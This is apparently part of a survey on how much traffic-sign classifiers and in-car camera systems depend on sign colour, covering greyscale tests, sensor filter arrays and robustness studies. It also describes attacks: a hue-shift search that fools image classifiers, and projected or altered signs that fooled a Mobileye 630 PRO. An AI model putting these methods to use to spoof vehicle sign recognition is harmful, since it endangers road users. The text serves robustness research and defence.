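In *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018) used the same signs to test whether a classifier can ignore colour after seeing it. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns a set of filters by reproducing its own input, on patches of 8 by 8 pixels from everyday colour photographs. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the filters separated into those that responded to areas of colour and those that responded to edges.

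The team sorted the filters by kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Edge filters score high because they have a few large weights in one place, while colour filters score low because their weights are spread over the whole patch. The team then switched off the colour filters and trained a simple classifier on the edge filters' responses.

That classifier's accuracy stayed high and steady at every level of colour loss. All the other methods with colour input got worse as the colour faded, including one that used the same autoencoder with its colour filters switched on. The edge filters still received colour images, so a classifier can be insensitive to colour without a greyscale camera or training set.

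Classifiers that used only greyscale intensity were just as steady but scored lower than all the others at the first four levels. These simple methods did better with a little remaining colour than with none. The edge-only classifier did not have this weakness, which suggests that good filters made up for the missing hue.

More recent work on the same images suggests that the dependence on colour comes from the training data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained networks on unaltered signs and signs with the mildest colour loss, then tested them on stronger levels up to full greyscale. An ordinary network's accuracy started at about 90 per cent and fell by up to 10 per cent. A network with adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels, lost up to 20 per cent. Two networks with model-based training lost almost nothing. This method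 uses a separate model to learn how mild colour loss changes an image and to produce altered copies for training. None of the networks was trained on fully grey signs, so a modest amount of suitable variation was enough to remove most of the dependence.

The poor result for adversarial training is harder to explain. Small changes to pixel values can disrupt fine edges more easily than large areas of paint, so this training may lead a network to rely on broad patches of colour, though no experiment here tests this.

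Adding more training images helps less. *CURE-TSR* also tried extra images from a driving simulator, some with colour loss, and its convolutional network gained 3.2 points on the colourless test signs. The intensity-based classifiers, which don't use colour, gained about as much, so most of the benefit probably came from the greater variety of angles and lighting.

Networks trained on everyday objects show the same pattern in a milder form. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks trained in colour lost 4.81 per cent on average when the test images were grey, and people lost 1.88 per cent. Funt and Zhu (2018), in *Does Colour Really Matter?*, found that ResNet-50's error rate rose by 12 per cent without colour. When they examined images that only the colour version got right, colour often seemed to help separate an object from its background or from something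 in front of it. A sign classifier should need less of that help than a detector, because its input is already cropped tightly around the sign.

### Which signs suffer most

An average over 43 sign types can hide a large loss on a few of them. Stallkamp and colleagues give the final competition results by sign group. The table compares the greyscale network with the colour committee, the best human reader, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer) that used only edge directions.

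| Per cent correct | Colour committee | Greyscale network | Edge directions | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.61 | 95.95 | 98.32 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.13 | 99.87 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 94.44 | 87.50 | 98.89 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 97.18 | 99.27 | 100.00 |
| Danger | 99.07 | 98.03 | 92.08 | 99.21 |
| Signs of unique shape or design | 99.22 | 98.63 | 98.73 | 100.00 |

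The greyscale network had its highest error rates on signs that end a restriction and on blue mandatory signs. These two groups make up about a sixth of the test images but a third of the network's errors.

Signs that end a restriction have almost no colour. The sign that ends an 80 limit shows a grey 80 crossed by dark bars, while the 80 limit sign has a red ring and no bars. Colour would help here by showing that the red is absent. However, the evidence is thin because the group has only 12 physical signs. The network misread 20 of their 360 images, so one or two difficult signs could account for the whole gap.

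The result for mandatory signs is somewhat firmer because it is based on 59 physical signs. The greyscale network misread 50 images and the colour committee misread two. But the random forest, which used no hue information, misread only 13, so blue is not essential for recognising these signs. They carry simple white arrows, which edge directions describe well.

Stallkamp and colleagues also found that the other methods mostly confused speed limits with other speed limits and danger signs with other danger signs, while the greyscale network's errors did not cluster in this way. That would make sense if colour mainly helps a classifier place a sign in the right family and the symbol identifies it within that family. But this is weak evidence, because the greyscale network also differed from the others in design.

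Colour does not always help when it is present. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) trained 108 networks on artificial images of 24 red-bordered signs that were blurred, shrunk or otherwise degraded. The networks misread the ban on overtaking as the ban on animal-drawn vehicles, although only the overtaking symbol contains red, and a person who could see just a red patch there could have ruled out the other sign.

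One priority-road sign, a white-edged yellow diamond, caused many of the colour committee's errors and shows the opposite problem. The committee failed on about half of the sign's images, those so overexposed that most of the yellow had disappeared. People generally have no difficulty with this sign because no other sign in the set is a diamond. The committee had apparently learned to rely on the yellow centre rather than the outline. Overexposure also removes the contrast between the centre and the white edge, so a greyscale network might have failed on the same images.

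### Larger sign sets and newer networks

Scores on GTSRB are now too high to show how much colour helps. GTSRB's *Results* list a best score of 99.71 per cent, from a convolutional network that can straighten and re-centre its input. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher et al., 2025) reports 99.9 per cent for ConvNeXt-Small, a more modern convolutional network. ConvNeXt-Small therefore misreads only about 13 images, too few to reveal a benefit from colour or almost any other factor.

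The near-perfect score also overstates how well the network would do on other images. Sielemann and colleagues tested it on computer-generated images of the same 43 sign types, with artificial wear, dirt and varied lighting, and its accuracy fell to between 87 and 89 per cent. A network trained on the artificial images scored about 98 per cent on the real ones. Colour could help or mislead a network considerably on images as unfamiliar as the artificial ones were to the first network.

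The full dataset from Sielemann and colleagues has 105,500 images of 211 German sign types. The software that produces it fades red, orange, yellow, green and blue paint separately and simulates white balance errors, so researchers could use it to measure how a classifier responds to each. Sielemann and colleagues demonstrated such a test with motion blur, but not with colour.

The largest collection to date also lacks a test that removes colour. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this collection of more than a million images, covering 454 sign types from around the world. It compares conventional networks with newer models that learn from images and text together, such as CLIP, which did well on rare signs and on signs from regions left out of its training. The paper's four special tests cover new regions, rare signs, unclear images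 and written descriptions of the signs.

*Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) varied the treatment of colour, but with an older kind of classifier, a support vector machine fed with gradient histograms. Accuracy ranged from about 88 to 91 per cent across several ways of preparing the images. Only conversion to YUV beat the unprepared images on every measure, with an accuracy of 91.25 per cent. These differences are small, and a modern network can learn to separate colour from luminance without this conversion. The half-point loss measured in 2017 is still a result for one small network on GTSRB, and it may not hold for current models.

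## Can a change of colour alone make a classifier misread a sign?

Changing only hue and saturation can make a network misclassify almost any photograph of an everyday object. Traffic sign classifiers trained on colour images also make many more errors when the signs change colour. However, the main test on signs also altered brightness and may have damaged fine detail, so it is less clear how much of the failure comes from hue.

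### Searching for a colour that fools the network

People name things mainly by their shape, so a blue frog is still a frog. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on this observation. It converts an image to HSV, chooses one hue shift $\delta_H$ and one saturation shift $\delta_S$, and applies them to every pixel:

$$H^*=(H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad S^*=\mathrm{clip}(S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad V^*=V.$$

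Hue runs from 0 to 1 here instead of 0 to 360 degrees, and the clip keeps saturation between 0 and 1. The attack then runs the network on the image. If the prediction hasn't changed, the attack draws two new shifts and tries again, up to 1,000 times. The hue shift can take any value from the start, but the saturation shift starts at zero and its permitted range grows with each attempt, because very grey or very garish pictures look unnatural. This is a black-box attack, since the attacker needs only the network's predictions.

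The attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent. The accuracy of a network with adversarial training fell from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent. Adversarial training usually covers only small changes to each pixel value, such as 8 levels out of 255, while turning a red sign border green can change a value by 170.

The 5.7 per cent figure is for the worst of up to 1,000 colourings of each image. A single random hue shift, which is closer to what an accidental colour change might do, fooled the network on just over 14 per cent of images. Among later studies, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies random shifts of up to half the colour circle, while *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses the network's gradients to find the most damaging shift.

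When Hosseini and Poovendran added images with randomly shifted colours to VGG16's training data, the network's accuracy under attack rose to 69.1 per cent, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.7 percentage points. The original network's low accuracy under attack was therefore largely due to its training data.

### Why a hue shift also changes brightness

The attack keeps Value fixed in order to preserve the structure of the object. But Value is only the largest of a pixel's three numbers, whereas luminance is a weighted sum of all three in which green counts most. A rotation of 120 degrees moves each number to the next channel, so the red (200, 30, 40) becomes the green (40, 200, 30). Value stays at 200, but luminance rises from

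$$0.299\times200+0.587\times30+0.114\times40\approx82$$

to

$$0.299\times40+0.587\times200+0.114\times30\approx133.$$

The table shows the same calculation for three sign colours.

| Colour | Luminance | After 120° | Luminance | After 240° | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (200, 30, 40) | 82 | (40, 200, 30) | 133 | (30, 40, 200) | 55 |
| Blue (0, 90, 180) | 73 | (180, 0, 90) | 64 | (90, 180, 0) | 133 |
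| Yellow (255, 200, 0) | 194 | (0, 255, 200) | 172 | (200, 0, 255) | 89 |

These changes would alter the input to a greyscale network. Turning a yellow warning diamond violet reduces the contrast between the background and a black symbol from 194 grey levels to 89. A 120-degree hue shift has the opposite effect on a no-parking sign. The diagonal nearly merges with the background in an ordinary greyscale image, but differs from it by 69 levels after the shift.

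Saturation shifts can change luminance even more. Lowering the saturation of the red by 0.5 gives (200, 130, 134), with a luminance of 151, so the border loses almost half its contrast with a white background. Raising saturation tints the white parts of a sign, because software has to assign a hue even to grey pixels.

A cleaner test would correct the luminance after each shift. Multiplying the green (40, 200, 30) by 0.62 gives a darker green, (25, 124, 19), with the same luminance as the original red. A greyscale network would then receive almost the same picture as before, and any new errors in a colour network would come from the change in hue or saturation. Hosseini and Poovendran did not make this correction, so their result does not show that the change in hue alone caused the errors.

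### When a new colour makes a different sign

A change of hue can alter the meaning of a traffic sign, whereas it can't turn one of the animals or vehicles in CIFAR-10 into another. Shifting the yellow of an American warning diamond by just 16 degrees gives the orange of a roadworks warning. A classifier that then changes its answer is correct, so the altered picture isn't an adversarial example. By contrast, a speed limit sign whose red ring has been turned green matches no other sign, and a driver would probably still read the number. A fair colour attack on signs therefore needs a list of permitted shifts for each type of sign.

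Recolouring a sign also has a drawback for an attacker, since people notice it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) points out that new colours may look like tampering. Its attack therefore penalises changing the red, green and blue channels by different amounts, which favours lighter and darker marks over coloured ones.

### Proving that no hue shift works

A search that tests individual hue angles can miss a damaging angle between two of them. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can rule out damaging angles across a whole range. The paper tests the method on three datasets, including GTSRB.

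The method relies on how simply a pixel changes as its hue rotates. For the red of the earlier examples, every channel equals $30+170\varphi$, where $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the angle. Within each sixth of the colour circle, one channel rises or falls linearly and the other two stay constant. A standard network layer can compute functions made of straight segments, so Mohapatra and colleagues put this calculation in front of the classifier as an extra layer. The combined network takes only the angle as input, and existing verification software can calculate limits on its output over a range of angles. If the correct sign type always scores highest within those limits, no hue shift in that range can change the answer for that image.

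Older methods had to translate the hue shift into a limit on how far each pixel value could move. Turning the red back by 10 degrees moves its blue value by 28 levels, so an older method would have to allow every value in the picture to move independently by up to 28 levels, including in noise patterns that no hue shift could produce. Mohapatra and colleagues report guaranteed ranges about 100 to 1,000 times as large as those from the older approach. The guarantee applies only if every pixel turns by the same angle, so it doesn't cover someone repainting only the border of a sign.

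### Wrong white balance

On the road, a colour change across the whole picture most likely comes from the light or the camera's white balance. Suppose the camera corrects daylight as if it were light from a warm lamp, multiplying the red, green and blue channels by 0.8, 1 and 1.6, the gains from the earlier grey-card example.

| Surface | Correct R, G, B | Hue | With wrong gains | Hue | Luminance before and after |
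|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red border | 200, 30, 40 | 356° | 160, 30, 64 | 344° | 82, 73 |
| Yellow ground | 255, 200, 0 | 47° | 204, 200, 0 | 59° | 194, 178 |
| Orange ground | 255, 130, 0 | 31° | 204, 130, 0 | 38° | 153, 137 |
| White ground | 240, 240, 240 | None | 192, 240, 255 | 194° | 240, 227 |

The white balance error moves red and yellow in opposite directions around the colour circle and turns white a pale blue-green. No single hue rotation does this, so training on random rotations imitates the error poorly. The contrast between the red border and the white background falls only from 158 levels to 154, so a greyscale network should cope well. The signs at risk are those with similar hues, since the orange background is now almost halfway to the normal yellow. Even so, a sign classifier could lose little accuracy, because these hue changes are much milder than the ones that fooled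 VGG16.

### Recoloured signs from around the world

In *VISAT*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test on signs. They cut sign images out of the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a worldwide collection of street photographs, and used 242,263 for training and 30,283 for testing. They labelled each of the 401 sign classes by colour, shape, symbol and text. A stop sign, for example, has the colour label "red, white".

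They then trained networks with a shared body and four outputs, one for each kind of label. One was ResNet-152, a very deep convolutional network. The other was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and learns how they relate. Both had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In a second version of each network, the team kept the body fixed and trained only the four outputs.

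To recolour a test image, the software sorts its pixels into three clusters of similar colour and looks for a large, compact cluster near the centre, which is usually the sign's background. If the cluster has a clear colour, the software swaps the largest of its average red, green and blue values with one of the others. If it is white or black, the software sets two of the three values to zero.

If the network's outputs were independent, recolouring would affect only the colour output. In fact all four got worse.

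| Per cent wrong, before and after recolouring | Colour | Shape | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 8.6, 32.2 | 8.3, 25.9 | 11.3, 26.5 | 4.2, 12.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7.6, 31.9 | 7.6, 26.5 | 11.1, 26.4 | 4.0, 12.2 |
| ResNet-152, outputs only | 28.5, 47.0 | 27.4, 37.5 | 39.1, 39.2 | 15.5, 15.6 |
| ViT-B/32, outputs only | 19.9, 36.4 | 19.1, 27.3 | 31.9, 35.8 | 12.7, 14.7 |

For the fully trained ResNet-152, errors rose by 23.6 points on colour, 17.6 on shape, 15.2 on symbol and 8.2 on text. The increases were almost the same across five training runs with different random starts, so chance in training does not explain them. The vision transformer did no better, although it had been much more robust to image noise than ResNet-152.

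The ResNet-152 with only its outputs trained had a symbol error of about 39 per cent on clean, noisy, blurred and recoloured images alike, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to nearly every picture. Its apparent robustness on symbols and text is therefore misleading. Always giving the most common text label would probably produce an error of about 15.6 per cent. Compared with that, the fully trained network's text error of 12.5 per cent is a severe loss of accuracy, even though text had the smallest increase in error in percentage points.

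### How much of the loss comes from hue?

Yu and colleagues interpret the errors as evidence of spurious correlations, in which the shape, symbol and text outputs rely on colour when they should not. That is plausible, because training on thousands of red octagons does little to make a network separate "red" from "octagon". But the recolouring also changes brightness, most of all on white signs. If a speed limit sign's white background of 240 becomes pure blue, its luminance falls to 27, and digits with a luminance of 20 almost vanish in greyscale. The colour network still receives the full contrast in the blue channel, but in the red and green channels the digits are now slightly lighter than the background. Ordinary signs never look like this, so the network may fail to read the number even if it has learned nothing about which colour belongs to which sign.

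Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the recolouring also works poorly at low resolution, and many of their images show distant signs. In a small picture, the pixels of a thin digit blend with the background. The software may put some of them in the background cluster and paint over them, which would damage text and symbols.

Another of their tests helps separate lost detail from changed colour. It uses the saturation setting of ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificial image faults. The setting's second step leaves about a tenth of each pixel's saturation and keeps every outline in place. The error rate of an ordinary ResNet-152 trained to name the 401 classes rose from 7.7 to 18.7 per cent. In the vision transformer with only its outputs trained, shape errors rose by 8.5 points, against 8.1 for recolouring, and symbol errors by 3.8 points, against 4.0. Accuracy can therefore fall this much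 without damage to detail. But the setting also keeps Value fixed, so the red border becomes a light grey with a luminance of 188, and its contrast with white falls from 158 levels to 52. Neither test separates the effect of hue from that of luminance.

Yu and colleagues appear to compare the colour output with the original labels, so correctly identifying the new colour would count as an error. If recolouring had worked on every image, an output based only on colour would have been wrong almost every time, but ResNet-152's colour output still gave the original label for about 68 per cent of the images. The network may have inferred the usual colour from the shape or the word on the sign, or the recolouring may have left many signs almost unchanged. For example, a black background stays black when two of its colour values are set to zero.

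Yu and colleagues also attacked each output with projected gradient descent. They allowed changes of up to 0.2, which is 51 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Attacking the colour output of ResNet-152 raised colour errors to 54.9 per cent and shape errors from 8.3 to 53.7 per cent. In the vision transformer, both error rates exceeded 98 per cent.

This is weaker evidence about colour than it seems, because the attack on the colour output can change any pixel in any way and need not change the sign's visible colour. Attacking the text output of ResNet-152 also raised colour errors, to 44.5 per cent. All four outputs share one network body, so an attack that disrupts its features will disrupt every output that depends on them. The recolouring test is more informative because it starts from a visible change in the sign.

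### Equal accuracy can hide different cues

Ordinary test scores do not show how a classifier will respond to changed colours. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained networks on six collections of photographs and tested them on images in true colour, in greyscale and with the colour channels switched. The switch turns the red (200, 30, 40) into the blue (30, 40, 200), the same change as the 240-degree hue rotation in the earlier table. The table here gives results for one design, ResNet-18, on photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

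| Per cent correct on flowers | True colours | Greyscale | Switched colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 |
| First trained on ImageNet | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| The same, with random colour changes | 97.5 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| The same, with switched channels in an earlier stage | 97.2 | 85.4 | 96.2 |

The last three networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but when the colours are switched, one gets 56 per cent right and another 96 per cent. The last network kept most of its tolerance for false colours even though the final stage of its training used only true colours.

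When networks were trained without colour changes, wrong colours did more harm than missing colours in all six collections. A recoloured sign might therefore mislead a network more than a faded one. The size of the effect depended mainly on the pictures and less on the network's design. Many flowers have similar shapes and differ in colour, which makes them an extreme case, so the size of these losses doesn't carry over to signs.

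Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found an even larger gap with greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained the same network design in three ways, and each version classified 99.5 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. The network trained only on ordinary digits classified 28.3 per cent of negatives (images with light and dark swapped) correctly, while the one also trained on negatives scored 99.5 per cent. The third scored 0 per cent because it had been trained to read each negative as the next digit up. It had learned that the same shape means different things depending on which part is lighter. A sign classifier needs a similar skill to tell maximum from minimum speed signs, so it should not rely on shape alone.

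Networks can also learn to use a colour cue that has nothing to do with the sign. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, pasted a small coloured rectangle into GTSRB images, with a different version for each sign type, and trained five network designs on the result. They then tested the networks on the original images and measured the F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and equals 1 when there are none. A vision transformer scored 0.13, compared with 0.92 after normal training. The score of M3, a small convolutional network, did not fall, so this dependence is not inevitable. Further training on attacked images raised the transformer's score to 0.93 or slightly more. The rectangles had a fixed position as well as a colour, so the experiment shows how easily a network can come to rely on a coloured patch, but not how much it relies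 on the colours of a normal sign.

Another approach is to leave out one feature and see whether a detector still finds the sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that detectors, but not people, would take for a stop sign. They removed one feature at a time from the text prompt and checked that it was missing from the picture. Detectors still accepted the picture as a stop sign in 69 per cent of tests without the usual colour, 62 per cent without the shape and 82 per cent without the text. People accepted the same kinds of picture 28, 35 and 19 per cent of the time, respectively.

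For detectors, shape mattered most, colour nearly as much and the word least, whereas people relied most on the word. The ranking of shape and colour is tentative because Ma and colleagues made only three pictures for each description. The generator also adjusted every picture to fool a detector, so it could make up for a missing colour with other patterns. Detectors still accepted 54 per cent of the pictures when shape, colour, text and pattern were all removed from the description.

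### Models that connect signs with words

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together. They might represent colour as a more separate concept because their training text contains phrases such as "red octagon". *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, the 2026 study of 454 sign types, includes several such models, among them LLaVA, which writes out the sign's name. Zhao and colleagues adapted LLaVA by training only the part that passes image features to the language model, so its knowledge of colour words did not change. They did not test whether it would still recognise a blue stop sign.

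*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) gives indirect evidence. Most of the small models distinguished colours and read signs well in artificial street scenes. Their accuracy on colour questions fell almost linearly with distance, while people's stayed high. On signs, the models from the Qwen family were nearly as accurate at 30 metres as close up. This suggests that they recognised signs mainly from something other than colour, perhaps the characters printed on them. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the study tested colours and signs in separate tasks.

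Descriptions of colour can also help to train an ordinary classifier. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) asked a vision-language model to describe each sign's shape, colours, border, background and symbols in one sentence. A text encoder turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and training pulled the classifier's image features towards the list for the correct sign. The language part is needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without it.

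Training with the text descriptions raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on GTSRB images with artificial shadows from 61.4 to 73.9 per cent. The shadows changed lightness, and the study included no recoloured signs. Each description also combined colour with every other feature, so the colour words may not have contributed to the gain. Training once with the full descriptions and once with the colour words deleted would show whether those words help.

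## Do the systems in cars on the road use sign colour?

At least one widely sold system apparently did not need sign colour. In tests from 2019 and 2022, the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera that owners can add to a car, accepted every wrongly coloured sign that researchers projected in front of it. Many car cameras also record colour poorly because their makers gave priority to sensitivity in the dark. Researchers have since fooled several newer cars with printed patterns, but the main studies did not change colour alone, so they provide little evidence of how much these cars rely on it.

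### Projected signs in false colours

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested a Mobileye 630 PRO, which has a camera behind the windscreen and a small display that shows the driver upcoming signs. They drove a Renault Captur carrying the system at about 25 km/h towards a white screen, with a portable projector placed 2.5 metres from the screen. After checking that the system recognised a projected sign in its true colours, they projected the same sign in other colours. The system recognised every version, including a speed limit sign in black and white.

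Changes to the outline mattered much more. When Nassi and colleagues gave a speed limit sign seven other outlines, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star, the system recognised none of them. They concluded that it uses only the shape of a sign.

*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with the same type of car and arrangement, and the system again accepted every sign. Its examples show three signs in true colours and three in colours that no real sign uses. Neither paper gives the number of signs or colour schemes tested. If only three recoloured signs were tested, three acceptances would be compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 37 per cent, at which the system would accept all three about 5 per cent of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$).

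The tests also recorded only whether the system recognised a sign. A false colour might have delayed recognition until the car was closer, but the team measured detection distance only for signs of different sizes. Because the signs were projected, the result may not hold for painted signs in daylight. A projector cannot produce black and can only leave part of the screen unlit, and the 2019 team found that projection worked best in the evening and at night.

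Another of the 2019 tests suggests a different explanation for the colour result. The team projected 21 speed limits, most of which no real sign shows, and the system ignored 15 of them. It displayed 5 correctly, but it read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It seems to have matched some unfamiliar signs to the nearest one it knew. Such a system could accept a speed limit with a green ring even if it measured colour, because no other sign would fit better. The tests therefore show that the 630 PRO did not require the right colour, but not that it ignored colour. Projecting two real signs that differ mainly in colour would have been a stricter test of whether it used colour.

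### Why a car maker might give up colour

Nassi and colleagues attributed the result to the way the system classifies signs, but the camera may never have recorded the colours. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Mobileye 630 uses the MT9V024 sensor, which comes in monochrome, in full colour with the Bayer mosaic, and in a version that records only red and overall brightness. The paper does not specify which version Mobileye chose. Vision Systems Design's *Another step toward a driverless car reality* describes an earlier Mobileye camera whose sensor came with the same three options. If the 630 has the monochrome version, the software would have received every projected sign in grey.

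Karanam (2013), in *Interfacing Red/Clear Sensors to ADSP-BF609 Blackfin Processors*, a technical note from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains why such sensors exist. Typical machine-vision software used only light intensity, so manufacturers made monochrome sensors for driver assistance. But some tasks needed to detect red, such as finding traffic lights, the rear lights of other cars and red speed limit signs. Manufacturers therefore designed the red-clear-clear-clear (RCCC) array, which keeps the red filter in each block of four cells and replaces the two green filters and the blue one with clear ones. A related design, red-clear-clear-blue (RCCB), also keeps the blue filter.

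Clear filters help because coloured ones block much of the light. *ISETHDR* (2024), a study that simulates cameras in driving scenes, reports that each filter in a typical Bayer array loses roughly two thirds of the photons that reach it. A clear cell would therefore collect about three times as much light as a coloured one. The practical gain can be smaller. Avnet's *onsemi Image Sensors* reports that the clear cells in one commercial design produce about twice the signal of the green cells.

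The cost is easiest to work out for RCCB, which has no green cells. Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) treats the clear signal $C$ as the sum of red, green and blue, so software can recover green by subtraction:

$$G=C-R-B.$$

Subtraction adds up the noise of all three measurements. Suppose a dim grey surface sends 100 photons of each colour to every cell. Photon counts vary randomly by about their square root, so a green cell would record 100 give or take 10, a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. A clear cell records 300 give or take 17, which raises the ratio for brightness to 17. But the green value that the software derives has a ratio of only

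$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{300+100+100}}\approx4.5.$$

In this example, which leaves out electronic noise, the camera measures brightness 1.7 times as well as before and green less than half as well. The gain matters more than the loss for a system that reads signs mainly by their light and dark parts.

Bright light also makes colour less reliable. Imatest describes a picture in which red and yellow traffic lights were indistinguishable because the red channel had reached its maximum. A reflective sign lit by headlights might cause the same problem, since the subtraction fails if any of the three channels is at its maximum.

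Sensor makers advertise the gain as longer range and better vision in the dark. Sony (2017) announced a 7.42-megapixel RCCC sensor that could capture road signs 160 metres away and record objects in 0.1 lux, about as dark as moonlight. The 0.1 lux figure is only partly due to the clear filters. In the dark, the sensor also adds up the signals of four cells, which raises its sensitivity from 784 to 2,666 millivolts but reduces detail. At 160 metres, a sign 60 centimetres wide would be about 26 pixels wide in the picture, if Sony's specified 32-degree lens spans the picture's full width. Only every second row and column has red cells, so the sensor would measure red at about 13 by 13 points on the sign.

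Using colour can also cause problems for manufacturers that sell in many countries. Wueller points out that Switzerland and France use exactly opposite sign colours, so a system that uses colour has to account for its location.

### What a clear cell records

The table applies Imatest's sum to the sign colours used earlier, plus a green for direction signs. It leaves out infrared light. A monochrome camera has only the clear value, an RCCC camera adds the red share, and an RCCB camera adds the red and blue shares.

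| Surface | R, G, B | Clear value | Red share | Blue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red border | 200, 30, 40 | 270 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| The same, hue turned by 120° | 40, 200, 30 | 270 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Blue ground | 0, 90, 180 | 270 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green ground | 0, 110, 70 | 180 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Yellow ground | 255, 200, 0 | 455 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Orange ground | 255, 130, 0 | 385 | 0.66 | 0 |
| White ground | 240, 240, 240 | 720 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

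Gómez-Moreno and colleagues used the red share to find red pixels in their Spanish inventory system. An RCCC camera can therefore apply the half of their rule that checks for red, but not the half that checks for too much green. It can tell a red border from a blue one, which a monochrome camera cannot do here because both have a clear value of 270. Blue and green both have a red share of zero, so an RCCC camera can separate them only by brightness.

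The red shares of yellow and orange differ by 0.10, which might be enough to tell them apart in good light with a correct white balance. But real paints are less pure than these examples. indie Semiconductor's *Driver Safety and Automation* says that red is the only colour an RCCC camera can identify definitively, and that yellow and white road markings are harder to tell apart with this array.

Engineers disagree about how much colour the intermediate designs lose. *Challenges of Advancing Automotive Imaging*, an AutoSens article about onsemi's sensors, describes the output of RCCB and a red-yellow-yellow-cyan array as colour-accurate. *4×4 RGBC*, also from AutoSens, proposes a new array and attributes the Bayer mosaic's continued use to RCCB's compromised colour accuracy. Independent measurements have mostly been of traffic lights. *Optimization of automotive color filter arrays for traffic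 light color separation* (Weikl, Schroeder and Stechele, 2020) found that common automotive arrays separated the lights' colours poorly, and *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities* (Funatsu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that some had difficulty with yellow and red.

These losses can be avoided. Weikl and colleagues optimised the filters and restored good colour separation with only a small loss of sensitivity. The *ISETHDR* simulation replaced only one of the two green filters with a clear one, so the sensor kept all three colours. A neural network then reconstructed pictures that were better than those of an ordinary colour sensor in very low light and equally good in brighter scenes. In *The GYYCy Color Filter Array*, Singh, Singh and Singh (2026) drop even the red filter, which all the high-sensitivity car arrays had kept for red lights and signs. They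 calculate red from the difference between yellow and green cells, and report that both sensitivity and colour accuracy improve.

### What cars are known to use

Car makers rarely publish which version of a sensor they buy, so the sources here don't establish which colour filters a particular car has. OMNIVISION's *OmniBSI Split-Pixel Sensor with RCCC Color Filter* offers a sensor for front-view driver assistance, including traffic sign detection. Sony expected its 2017 sensor to work with Mobileye's EyeQ4 and EyeQ5 processors. Until then, according to Image Sensors World's *Sony Releases Stacked Automotive Sensor* (2017), Mobileye's reference designs had mostly used sensors from ON Semi, now onsemi.

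The most detailed information is about Tesla and comes from outside the company. Electrek's comparison lists RCCC filters for the cameras of Hardware 3, an earlier generation of Tesla's driving computer, and the Bayer mosaic for those of its successor, Hardware 4. Electrek says the change gives truer colour for signs, lights and road markings. *Autopilot Processors and Hardware MCU HW Demystified*, on the enthusiast site TeslaTap, lists monochrome cameras for the first generation, then RCCC and later RCCB. A post in the forum thread *FSD HW3 clarification* likewise places the switch from RCCC to RCCB at Hardware 2.5, which is hard to reconcile with Electrek's entry for Hardware 3. If Electrek is right about Hardware 4, at least one large manufacturer has returned to full colour. The software could then use hue, but this would not show that it does.

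### What a colour-blind system ignores and accepts

A system that does not record hue is immune to some of the attacks that defeat colour networks. Turning the hue of a red border by 120 degrees leaves its clear value at 270, so in this idealised calculation a monochrome camera would record no change. However, an attacker who can choose any hue can still choose one that alters brightness. A turn of 60 degrees produces the yellow (200, 190, 30), which has a clear value of 420, so the border would stand out less from a white background of 720.

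Signs are also easier to fake when a system ignores their colour. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a lottery advertisement that showed winning numbers. They changed a 35 to a 30, because the Mobileye 630 PRO did not recognise limits of 35 km/h, and attached the printed advertisement to the back of a car. When the test car followed, its display showed a speed limit of 30. In a second test the display showed a limit of 50, which came from a number already on the original advertisement. The system also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. A check for a red border would make accidental readings like the 50 rarer, but it would not stop an attacker who prints a red border.

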